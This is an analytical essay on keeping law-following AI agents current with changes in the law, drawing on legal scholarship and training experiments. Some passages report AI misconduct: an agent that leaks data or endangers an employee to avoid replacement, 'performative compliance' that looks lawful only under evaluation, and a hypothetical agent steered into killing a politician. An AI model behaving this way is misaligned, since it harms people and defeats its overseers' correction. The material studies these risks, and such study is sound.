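# Keeping an AI agent's knowledge of the law current when obedience to law is trained in

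## Two ways to make an agent obey the law, and the ways law changes

An AI agent is software, usually directed by a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, filling in forms, sending messages or making payments. Companies and public agencies now give agents work that would place a human employee under legal duties. There are two broad ways to keep agents within the law. Whoever deploys an agent can supply the relevant rules with the job, or the developer can train the agent to obey the law whatever its instructions. The law keeps changing as legislatures pass and repeal statutes and courts reinterpret them, but a trained model stays the same until its developer trains it again.

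A principal is anyone whose instructions an agent acts on, whether the developer that made it, the operator, or a user. The operator is the business or agency that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, which the agent receives at the start of every task and users often never see. Training gives a model its abilities and dispositions. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts text well and then so that it behaves as the developer prefers. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, so a statute passed a month later has no effect on the trained model. Retrieval can fill such gaps by having the agent fetch documents while it runs and reason from them instead of from memory.

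### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a *Fordham Law Review* article by four legal scholars, makes the fullest case for building obedience to law into agents. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a later report on a conference about the idea, gives the shortest definition of a law-following AI, as one that refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

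The article illustrates illegal orders with an invented president who is losing her re-election race and orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, whereas law-following agents would have refused. An agent can also break the law while carrying out a lawful order. For example, it might break into a competitor's email when a user asks what that competitor plans to charge next year.

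O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this kind of agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and weighs the consequences of breaking the law like any other drawback. A henchman will often behave lawfully. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps scrupulously to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the cargo at risk. The two designs behave differently when breaking the law would benefit the principal and would probably go unnoticed. They predict substantial demand for henchmen, since principals would see every built-in legal limit as a hindrance to getting things done.

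Part of the reason an agent's loyalty should stop at the law comes from agency law, the body of rules about people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must obey the principal's instructions, but only if they are lawful. A promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable as a contract, and an agent who commits such an act on orders is still personally liable for it. O'Keefe and colleagues find that these doctrines rest on an assumption that the agent has a duty to obey the law that no principal's order can cancel. Because the law imposes duties on persons, software currently has no such duty. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights, and to require developers and deployers to ensure that the agents are designed to comply with the law.

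In the United States, a soldier ordered to assassinate a politician has a legal duty to refuse and faces prosecution for obeying. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that an AI agent faces no comparable threat, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Suing the agent's principal afterwards is a weak substitute when the principal is the state, because immunity doctrines shield governments and officials from many claims. The restraint would then have to come from the agent itself.

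The argument is strongest for government work, which is also where its proponents emphasise it most. At the 2025 workshop, which O'Keefe and colleagues summarise, some participants thought that liability rules could give private companies adequate incentives, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human ones. Another recurring worry was that talk of an agent's own duties might draw attention away from its developers.

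The proposal is also narrower than its name suggests, covering core parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Its proponents are unsure how much further it should go. They also accept that an agent might sometimes do something possibly illegal, since nobody expects perfect compliance from people either. The workshop report also cautions that if machines applied every rule all the time, rules that officials rarely enforce would have effects their drafters never intended.

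Much of the earlier legal scholarship on machines that obey rules treated obedience as a programming job, in which engineers would translate a small, fixed set of rules into code before the system went into service. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey gave the example of a court that orders a robot not to take race into account, and wrote that somebody would have to turn that order from legal prose into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reject this picture because it assumes that computers cannot work with open-textured language, meaning wording such as "reasonable care" whose application calls for judgment. That assumption no longer holds, because language models can read statutes as written. A fixed list also covers only the kinds of dilemma that its programmers foresaw.

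They want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" (a phrase from an earlier book on the subject) among their basic drives, rather than a list of commands that somebody updates from time to time. Because the commitment is to the law in general, its content is supposed to change when the law changes.

The agent then has to find out what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to be able to find the applicable laws, reason about them, track relevant changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases. They note that AI systems can already use search tools to ground their reasoning in current statutes and case law. The test results they cite were uneven. On LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Those figures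 are from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. According to the workshop report, GPT-5, which is no longer new, scores almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. But a benchmark with a fixed answer key measures skill with the law as it stood when the key was written, so it is poor evidence of how well a model tracks changes. Even an agent that tracks changes flawlessly needs a source for them, which raises the question of who controls that source.

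### Supplied rules and a trained-in commitment

Suppose an online tobacco shop uses an agent to take orders. Under a design with supplied rules, the agent receives the legal rules while it runs, either in its standing instructions or in a policy document the operator attaches. One line might give the minimum age for buyers. The agent turns away younger customers because of that line, and it stops doing so if the operator deletes it.

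A trained-in commitment is a disposition, produced by training, to obey the law whatever the agent's instructions say. An agent with this commitment turns away the under-age customer even if its instructions never mention age, and even if they tell it to sell to anyone with a credit card.

In the *Fordham* article, O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following AI as a kind of behaviour and allow that there may be more than one way to produce it. Most readers, however, have taken the proposal to mean building obedience to law into the agent in advance, and its proponents encourage that reading. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, for example, write of agents "trained to refuse" certain illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical assessment by Hernandez Delgado (2025), describes the aim as embedding legal compliance as a "superordinate design objective", one that ranks above the agent's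 other goals.

Working systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the February 2025 version required models to comply with applicable laws. They also quote a principle favouring responses with the least connection to illegal activity, from the 2023 "constitution" that Anthropic used in training its Claude models. Models trained in this way also receive instructions when they are used. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, sets out a chain of command in which models follow the Spec together with applicable instructions from the company, from developers who build applications on the models, and from users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their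 applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both.

The October 2026 revision relies more on what the model learned in training. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Researchers in law and AI likewise treat the two routes as compatible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends both training models in legal reasoning and the canons of construction (the customary rules for reading statutes) and equipping agents with tools.

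An agent may therefore have both a general disposition against lawbreaking from its training and a list of particular rules from its operator. The distinction between the two designs still matters because a change in the law reaches each in a different way.

### The kinds of legal change

Law comes from several places. The workshop report lists constitutions, statutes and case law as its main authoritative sources, and to these one can add the regulations and rulings of government agencies. A change in any of them can alter what an agent may lawfully do. The table gives one example of each kind of change and marks whether the wording of a statute changes with it. (The European regulation in the second row counts as a statute for this purpose.)

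| Kind of change | Example | Does the statute's text change? |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. | Yes, new text appears. |
| Delayed commencement | The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, but the duties in it applied only from 25 May 2018. | No. The text was complete two years before it applied. |
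| Amendment | In December 2019 the US Congress raised the federal minimum age for tobacco sales from 18 to 21. | Yes. |
| Repeal | In 2022 the UK Parliament repealed the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011. | Yes, the text ceases to be law. |
| Expiry | A US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in September 2004. | No new text. The end date was in the original act. |
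| A court strikes a rule down | In 2018 the US Supreme Court held unconstitutional a 1992 act that stopped states from authorising sports betting. | No. |
| A court suspends a rule | In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked, nationwide, a statutory duty on companies to report who owns them. | No. |
| A court overrules its own precedent | In 2022 the US Supreme Court, in *Dobbs*, overruled its 1992 abortion decision in *Casey*. | No. |
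| A new official interpretation | In December 2018 the US Department of Justice decided that the statutory ban on machine guns covers bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly. | No. |

When the law changes, most people think of enactment, amendment and repeal, which anyone can find by comparing the old statute book with the new one. Finding commencement and expiry also requires checking dates, because a law can take effect or lapse without any change to its text. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, began to apply on 25 May 2018, giving companies new duties although its wording was the same as the day before.

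Someone who reads only the statute will miss changes made by a court or an agency. The 1992 sports betting act stayed in the United States Code after the Supreme Court struck it down, because striking down a statute does not delete it. Courts can also reverse a suspension within days, without any change to the statute's text. Twenty days after the Texas judge blocked the ownership-reporting duty, an appeals panel lifted the block. Three days later another panel of the same court restored it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court lifted that judge's order again.

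An overruled decision may lose only part of its authority. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *Casey* in a footnote on the legal protection of fetuses, and add the standard legal note that *Dobbs* overruled it "on other grounds", meaning on a point other than the one they cite it for. An agent would therefore need to know which parts of *Casey* were overruled, not just that it was overruled.

Official interpretations can be just as unstable. Before 2018, the federal firearms bureau told makers of bump stocks that certain models were not machine guns. The Justice Department later treated bump stocks as machine guns, which made possessing one a crime, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in June 2024. The statutory definition of a machine gun did not change during this time.

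So besides a copy of the statute book, the tobacco shop's agent needs news of what legislatures, courts and agencies have done since its training cutoff, and the easiest source is often the operator who writes its instructions. In December 2019 an operator could truthfully have told the agent that the minimum age was now 21, or falsely told it, through the same channel, that Congress had abolished the age limit. If the agent believes every such message, its operator can override its commitment to the law by lying, but if it believes none of them, it will keep selling to nineteen-year-olds. The research agenda at the end of *Law-Following AI* lists ten questions, including concerns about presidents who interpret the law and single judges who might redirect every agent at once, but none is about how an agent should confirm that a law has changed. Can an agent with a trained-in commitment to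 the law stay current with it and still be independent of the people who command it?

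## Being committed to the law and knowing what it says

Whether an agent trained to obey the law can keep up with legal changes depends on what it learned to obey. Training might dispose it to obey whatever the law currently is, or to obey many particular rules that were law at the training cutoff. Both kinds of agent behave the same way until the law changes, so a developer who tests an agent on the day of its release may not know which kind it has built.

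### Obeying "the law" and obeying its rules

Philosophers use two Latin terms for this difference. Suppose Maria wants to read the country's best-selling novel. She may want a particular book that happens to top the list. Her desire is then *de re*, about the thing, and she will still want that book when it drops to fifth place. Or she may want to read whichever book is at the top, in which case her desire is *de dicto*, about the description. When another book takes first place, she will want that one instead, although she won't know which it is until she sees the new list.

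A commitment to the law can be *de re* or *de dicto*. In 2019, an agent with a *de re* commitment would have refused to sell tobacco to anyone under 18, and it would have kept using 18 after Congress raised the age to 21. An agent with a *de dicto* commitment would have switched to 21 once it learned of the change.

Michael Smith applied the distinction to ethics in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He observed that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably follows. Someone persuaded that they should vote for a different party, for example, becomes motivated to do so. A *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right would explain this, but Smith thought such a desire was a kind of fetish, because good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. His objection has less force against a commitment to law, because many legal rules,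 such as filing deadlines, have little to recommend them except that they are the rules.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the reasons such rules give "content-independent". In *Essays on Bentham* (1982), he pointed out that a person in authority can command many actions that have nothing in common and intend each command to be a reason for obeying it. Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a reason is content-independent when it has no direct connection with the action it supports. A taxpayer who files by 15 April because that is the legal deadline has such a reason. If Congress moved the deadline to 1 May, it would support filing by then instead.

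Respecting the law in this way is different from fearing its penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him. They want law-following agents to act as if they took what Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting rules as guides to conduct without necessarily thinking them morally right. But the bad man has reason to follow the legal news too, since a new statute can bring new penalties. A henchman's legal knowledge might therefore be current while a law-following agent's was two years out of date.

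Lawyers face a similar choice between fixed and changing content when one law refers to another. Static incorporation by reference adopts the other text as it stood on a certain date, while dynamic incorporation also adopts later changes. Under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, a statute's reference to another enactment normally includes its amendments, whereas a US federal regulation that incorporates an outside publication adopts only the approved edition.

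Criminal law on US federal land shows how the two methods differ in practice. In 1825 Congress applied state criminal law to places such as forts and dockyards where federal law did not already cover an offence. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Paul* (1832) that the act had adopted only the state laws that existed in 1825. Congress had to re-enact the provision repeatedly to catch up with the states. In 1948 it switched to a dynamic wording that adopts whatever state law is in force at the time of the offence. The Supreme Court upheld that wording in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), which concerned a prosecution for offences on a Texas air base under a state law from 1950.

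Teaching a model particular rules resembles the 1825 act, because the developer has to repeat the work to catch up with changes in the law. A *de dicto* commitment resembles the 1948 wording, except that an agent's conduct changes only when its beliefs about the law change. When Texas amends its criminal code, the law on the air base changes at once, even if nobody there has heard about it.

### One new permission and one new ban

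An agent takes orders for an online grocer in an invented state. At the agent's training cutoff, state law forbids delivering wine to homes and sets no age limit for energy drinks. Six months later, the legislature permits wine deliveries and bans the sale of energy drinks to anyone under sixteen. The table compares three agents that the grocer might use.

| Agent | Asked to deliver wine (now legal) | Asked to sell an energy drink to a 14-year-old (now illegal) | After seeing good evidence of both changes |
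|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the particular rules | Refuses | Sells | Still inclined to refuse the wine order, with no trained objection to the sale |
| Learned a general commitment but never checks | Refuses | Sells | Corrects both mistakes |
| Learned a general commitment and checks | Delivers | Refuses | Was already right |

The agent that learned the rules and the agent that never checks make the same mistakes until somebody shows them the new law. A developer could tell them apart only by presenting a change in the law, real or invented, and watching how each responded. The grocer could also give the agent that learned the rules the new age limit, but only as a supplied rule.

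The mistaken refusal to sell wine will also probably be noticed sooner than the unlawful sale of the energy drink. A customer who cannot get wine will complain, and the grocer has a commercial reason to fix the problem, but nobody involved in the energy drink sale has any reason to object. Outdated knowledge will therefore tend to last longest where it leads the agent to break the law.

An agent that looks up the law only when it remembers a relevant rule will miss new bans. It will check an order for wine, learn that delivery is now allowed, and deliver it, but it will not check a child's order for energy drinks if it remembers no rule about them. To catch new bans, it would need to look up the law for whole types of action, such as selling anything to a child, whether or not it remembers a restriction.

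### The claim that the law updates the target

Supporters of building law into AI systems often count the law's ability to change as an advantage. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues argue that existing legal processes update the target of legal alignment "automatically" (the quotation marks are theirs).

1. The standard that a legally aligned system should meet is the law itself, which the system's developer does not write.
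2. Legislatures change the law by enacting, amending and repealing statutes, and courts develop it through accepted methods of interpretation.
3. When the law changes, therefore, the standard changes too, without any action by the developer.

This conclusion is sound, but it concerns only the standard. To draw a conclusion about what the agent does, we also need to assume that the agent is committed to the law *de dicto*, meaning to whatever the law says, and that its beliefs about the law change when the law does. The three steps don't support the second assumption.

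When a developer revises its own constitution or model specification, it knows about the revision, chooses the date and can retrain its models to match. But legislatures don't time changes in the law to fit developers' training schedules. If the law is the standard, a model that met it on release can later fall short even though the model hasn't changed.

Kolt and colleagues concede much of this. They describe ensuring that AI systems can incorporate frequent and potentially substantial changes in the law as a further technical challenge. They add that the legal materials used to improve these systems, and the tests, will need regular updating. An outdated test would fail the grocer's agent for correctly delivering wine and pass the one that refused. To help agents work out which jurisdiction's law applies, they propose regularly updated legal databases that a system could query while it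 runs. These could also help supply the missing premise. The agent's beliefs about the law would then be current to the extent that the databases were current and the agent consulted them.

Law tends to react late to new technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Even an agent with perfectly current legal knowledge would still be affected by that delay.

### What examples teach and what explanations teach

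Whether training can produce a *de dicto* commitment is partly an experimental question. Developers often train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. But a model could draw several lessons from an example of an assistant refusing to deliver wine, including that wine deliveries are wrong, that alcohol is harmful, and that one should obey the law. More examples of the same refusal would not settle which lesson the model learns.

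Li, Wichers and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by teaching two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, the same cheese preferences with different explanations. They first trained each copy on synthetic documents that explained the preferences. One set of documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chat transcripts in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the transcripts were the same, the difference must have come from the explanations.

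The team also tried the method on a test of serious misconduct. In this test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by, for instance, leaking company data or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a specification explaining why fear of replacement distorts judgment and why good ends do not justify harmful means. They trained two larger models on documents about the specification, and then on simple conversations that showed the desired behaviour. The average rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. When the researchers used only conversations with written-out reasoning, the rates were 48 and 14 percent. Training on the documents alone also fell far short of the combined result.

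That advantage may depend on having few examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and the combined method beat examples alone at every size when the examples lacked written-out reasoning. When the examples included reasoning, enough of them reduced Qwen3-32B's misconduct to almost zero with or without the documents.

Another of their comparisons, closer to the problem of reading law, used three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the reasons for each rule, and one, equally long, added detailed sub-rules instead. Both additions reduced misconduct. They also measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B the rate was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with sub-rules and 2 percent with reasons. An agent that obeys statutes will have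 many opportunities for this sort of motivated reading, so the result is a reason to explain rules to it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a similar comparison on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined temptations very similar to those in the test, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a different kind of conversation, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as 85 million tokens of the reasoned refusals.

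To produce the reasoned refusals, the researchers gave the model a temporary instruction and removed it before training. Under the version that worked best, the model was to operate within "established societal rules and norms". If it found a rule unjust, it was to argue openly for a change but leave the final decision to humans. That is close to a content-independent reason, because the model should follow the rule even if it thinks the content is bad. One published response, however, adds the only kind of reason Holmes's bad man would care about. Explaining why it will not falsify records, the assistant cites its duty to stay within established rules, then says that tampering is grounds for termination.

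For an agent that must keep up with the law, the choice of explanation matters as much as having one. Suppose a developer explains the wine ban by describing alcohol's harms. After the legislature lifts the ban, alcohol is just as harmful, so the agent still has the reason it learned for refusing. It would have acquired a *de re* commitment to the old rule's purpose. To prepare the agent for repeal, the developer would need to explain that the legislature has the authority to decide the question and that the agent should accept the decision either way.

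The cheese experiment suggests that a developer could choose between these explanations, but neither team tested this by changing a rule after training to see whether the model's behaviour changed too. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on identical refusals, telling one copy that it refuses because the rules are good and the other that it refuses because the legislature made them. They could then show both copies convincing evidence that the rules had been repealed. A third copy, trained on the refusals alone, would show what examples teach without explanation.

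Other experiments suggest that the effects of training on documents about good conduct do not always generalise. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, or roughly 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the better action in fictional scenarios. A second copy was trained on documents in which the systems chose the worse action, and a third received neither set. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. Their average scores were not significantly different on tests in which they acted as agents.

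The conflict with the other results may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI used scenarios about AI behaviour and did not test documents explaining a specification, though it lists this as something to try. It also did no safety training afterwards, whereas Li and colleagues got their large improvements only by adding examples of good behaviour to the documents. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with fictional stories followed by fairly generic chat training, so the difference in content cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

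There is also evidence that a model can learn general dispositions from practice as well as from principles. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the domains used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. The cheese result still shows that when examples fit several lessons, an explanation can determine which one a model learns.

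A model might also learn something shallower than a rule or a reason. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to appear law-abiding during evaluation but behaves differently when oversight weakens. Kutasov and colleagues considered a related risk, that a model might memorise Anthropic's constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the document better also tended to behave better. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that a model committed to one version would also follow a revised one.

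They also found signs that good behaviour can depend on a particular character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Operators routinely give their agents new names, so a commitment to the law that weakens with a change of name would depend partly on instructions.

### What has to stay fixed

A commitment to obey "the law, whatever it is" has definite content because the test for what counts as law stays fixed, even though any particular rule can be dropped or replaced. This answers the objection that training would have nothing definite to instill if every rule could change. Similarly, Maria's wish to read the best-selling novel is definite even though the title changes, because she knows which list to consult and how to read it.

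In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a society whose only rules tell people what they must and must not do. Its members would have no way to settle doubts about what the rules were or to change them deliberately. Rules could only emerge or fade slowly as habits changed. Hart argued that legal systems solve these problems with rules about rules. Rules of change empower people to make and repeal rules. A rule of recognition provides a test for whether something is a valid rule of the system, such as whether Parliament has enacted it.

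Like Hart's imagined society, an agent that has learned only particular rules has many prohibitions and no way to tell when one has lapsed. To give it a *de dicto* commitment, a developer would have to teach it the rule of recognition and motivate it to follow whatever counts as law under that rule. The rule of recognition is much less to learn than the whole law, and it changes much more slowly. O'Keefe and colleagues make the related point, in comparing law with ethics, that people largely agree on the authoritative sources of law even where they disagree about what it requires.

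The law's rules about rules do change, though slowly. Kolt and colleagues note that law can, for example, alter which institutions may make regulations. From 1973 until the end of 2020, European regulations had direct legal force in the United Kingdom, so a list of valid sources that was correct in 2019 would have been wrong in 2021. An agent could cope with that change if it held the more basic test that whatever Parliament enacts is law, since Parliament both admitted European law and ended its direct force by statute. No statute establishes the most basic test. Hart held that it exists only because courts and other officials use it, so an agent's knowledge of it can also go out of date, most obviously after a revolution.

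The agent needs a stable way of interpreting the law as well as finding it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying entirely on its own reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. The agent could instead predict how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when a question of state law is unsettled. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, since an agent should not conclude that an act is lawful because it expects to be able to bribe the judge. The method also helps little with the many rules on government conduct that are unlikely ever to reach a court.

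Hernandez Delgado thinks that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may find a harmful action that the wording permits. To follow the law's spirit, the agent must work out the purpose behind each rule, and in Hernandez Delgado's view this means making the contested moral judgments that law-following was meant to replace. The objection is serious for hard cases, but less so for the grocer's agent, which needs no moral theory to see that a ban on wine deliveries has ended. An agent can use a rule's purpose to interpret it while it is in force, but should not treat that purpose as a reason to keep following the rule after its repeal.

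An agent with a fixed test for what counts as law still needs facts to apply that test. It may know that an act of the legislature can lift the wine ban, and be fully disposed to respect such an act, without knowing whether the legislature has passed one. It also cannot determine from the test alone whether a document that looks like a statute is genuine.

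## How a change in the law reaches each kind of agent

On 1 January 2025, Germany changed a few words in section 574b of its Civil Code, which covers how tenants object on grounds of hardship when a landlord ends their tenancy, for instance because they cannot find another home. The objection used to have to be in writing, which in German law means a document with a handwritten signature. It now requires only "text form", a readable statement that names its sender and that the recipient can keep, so an email is enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns the amendment into a question for language models. In the question, a tenant emails an objection in February 2025, and the landlord rejects it because it has no handwritten signature. The landlord is wrong under the amended law but would have been right two months earlier.

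Suppose a company that rents out thousands of German flats uses an agent to answer its tenants' letters. If the agent did not know about the amendment, it would tell tenants that valid objections were void, and some would leave homes they could have kept. The agent could learn of the change from its operator's policy or from its model's training.

### The route through supplied rules

One line of the company's policy requires the agent to treat an objection as invalid unless the tenant has signed it by hand. Correcting that line takes four steps, and the operator controls nearly all of them.

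Someone has to notice the change. The German parliament passed it in September 2024, and the official gazette published it on 29 October, so a company whose lawyers read the gazette had two months to prepare. But the amendment was a small part of a long act whose title mentions bureaucracy but not tenancy. A company without a lawyer on the task might find out only when a tenant complained, which could take any length of time.

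Someone then has to rewrite the policy, which takes perhaps an hour, though the old rule probably appears in more than one place. Under German law, landlords should tell tenants in good time how and by when they can object, so the company's standard termination letter also needs new wording. The termination still requires a handwritten signature. If an employee replaced "in writing" with "in text form" throughout the policy, the agent might start sending terminations by email, which would be void.

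Testing should catch that mistake. The company could check that the agent accepts an emailed objection, rejects one made by telephone, and refuses to send a termination by email. This might take a few hours or days, depending mostly on the company's engineers. The developer can also add delay. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would retire its Evals platform, which operators used for such tests, and the reusable prompt objects where some kept their instructions. Those operators had to move their tests and rules elsewhere.

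Deployment takes seconds because the agent receives its standing instructions again with every task. Since 3 September 2026, OpenAI has also let operators using GPT-6 Astra send further instructions during a response. An agent working through a pile of letters could therefore switch to the new rule partway through.

With preparation, a company could have had its agent accepting emailed objections from the first minute of 2025. It might not have done so, because the old rule suits the landlord: a tenant who believes that an objection has failed is more likely to move out. Leases give some idea of what to expect. Meirav Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, examined residential leases from the Boston area and found that landlords often included terms that the law would not enforce. Those leases were not instructions to an agent, and the problem was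 not always a recent change in the law, but landlords could easily have corrected them and many had not.

Operators can be slow even when delay hurts them. In March 2017 the makers of some widely used web software released a fix for a serious security flaw. The credit bureau Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on one of its public websites. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. Equifax knew about the flaw and had the fix, but it failed because it did not know every place where it was running the old software. Finding every template that repeats an old legal rule is difficult in the same way.

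### The route through training

For a trained agent, the amendment must first enter the training data. The developer then has to train the model, test it and release it, and the operator has to start using it.

The German amendment shows how long this could take until recently. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, a month before the gazette published the change, but released the model in November 2025. So the company's newest general-purpose model was ten months behind German tenancy law when it came out. Prior and colleagues included it in their tests because its knowledge ended before the change. GPT-5.2, which had later training data, followed in December 2025. An operator who always used OpenAI's latest model would still have waited more than eleven months for the new rule, with no way to shorten the wait.

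An amendment can also be in the training data without the model having learned it properly. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff, the date at which the data ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page describes as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that its training data ran to July 2025.

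One reason for the difference is that people keep writing about any period for years afterwards, so training data has little about the last months before its cutoff. This imbalance can be severe for statutes. When the tenancy amendment took effect, the web held more than two decades of guides, forum answers and sample letters telling tenants to sign their objections by hand. Training data that ended in the spring of 2025 would have contained the old rule far more often than the new one.

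Coverage can also vary by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that the model's knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. The card does not specify whether law is one of those domains. An operator who read only the March 2026 date could think the model's legal knowledge is fourteen months more current than it is.

*CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of China's national statute law models retained. It collected all 306 national statutes and their available earlier versions, 424 versions in all, and divided them into 64,849 entries. It then asked ten general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 to recite provisions and to locate them by number. The best model at locating them, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 percent of the time. When the models also had to name the right paragraph within the article,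 their average accuracy was about a third of what it was for articles alone. Even leading OpenAI models of the period frequently cited provisions that had been repealed or had never existed.

The test is harsh because the models could not look anything up, and an agent can know that an emailed objection is valid without knowing that the rule is in section 574b. Current models are also much better, but the errors over repealed provisions still matter because a later training cutoff would not necessarily prevent them. Xu and colleagues note that several versions of the same statute circulate online, and a model trained on the web will see many of them. They also found that the four models from Chinese companies were the best four at naming articles, and suggest that repetition in the training data may matter more than size. If so, an amendment in a small country will take longer to reach a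 model than one that newspapers around the world discuss.

### The gap between cutoff and release

Developers have shortened the delay considerably since GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Compare models* page gives the cutoffs of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the cutoff of their predecessor. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The dates for Anthropic's most capable public line come from the Fable 5.1 page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Models overview* pages, and its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google's *Gemini models* page supplies an older model for comparison. Where a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the gap in the table runs from the end of that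 month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 (date of model card) | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
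| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 June 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 5½ months |

GPT-5.1 came out more than thirteen months after its cutoff, whereas the 2026 models in the table came out between two and six months after theirs. The gap includes the time needed to finish training and test the model, so a developer could shorten it by skipping safety tests. That would be unwise if the agent's commitment to the law also depends on training, because without those tests the developer might not discover that the commitment was weak.

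A newer model is not always trained on newer law. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same stated cutoff so, judging by those dates, an operator who switched from one to the other in November gained no legal knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only eighteen days later. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has slightly more recent knowledge than Astra. Operators who want an agent with current legal knowledge therefore need to check the cutoff rather than rely on the version number or price.

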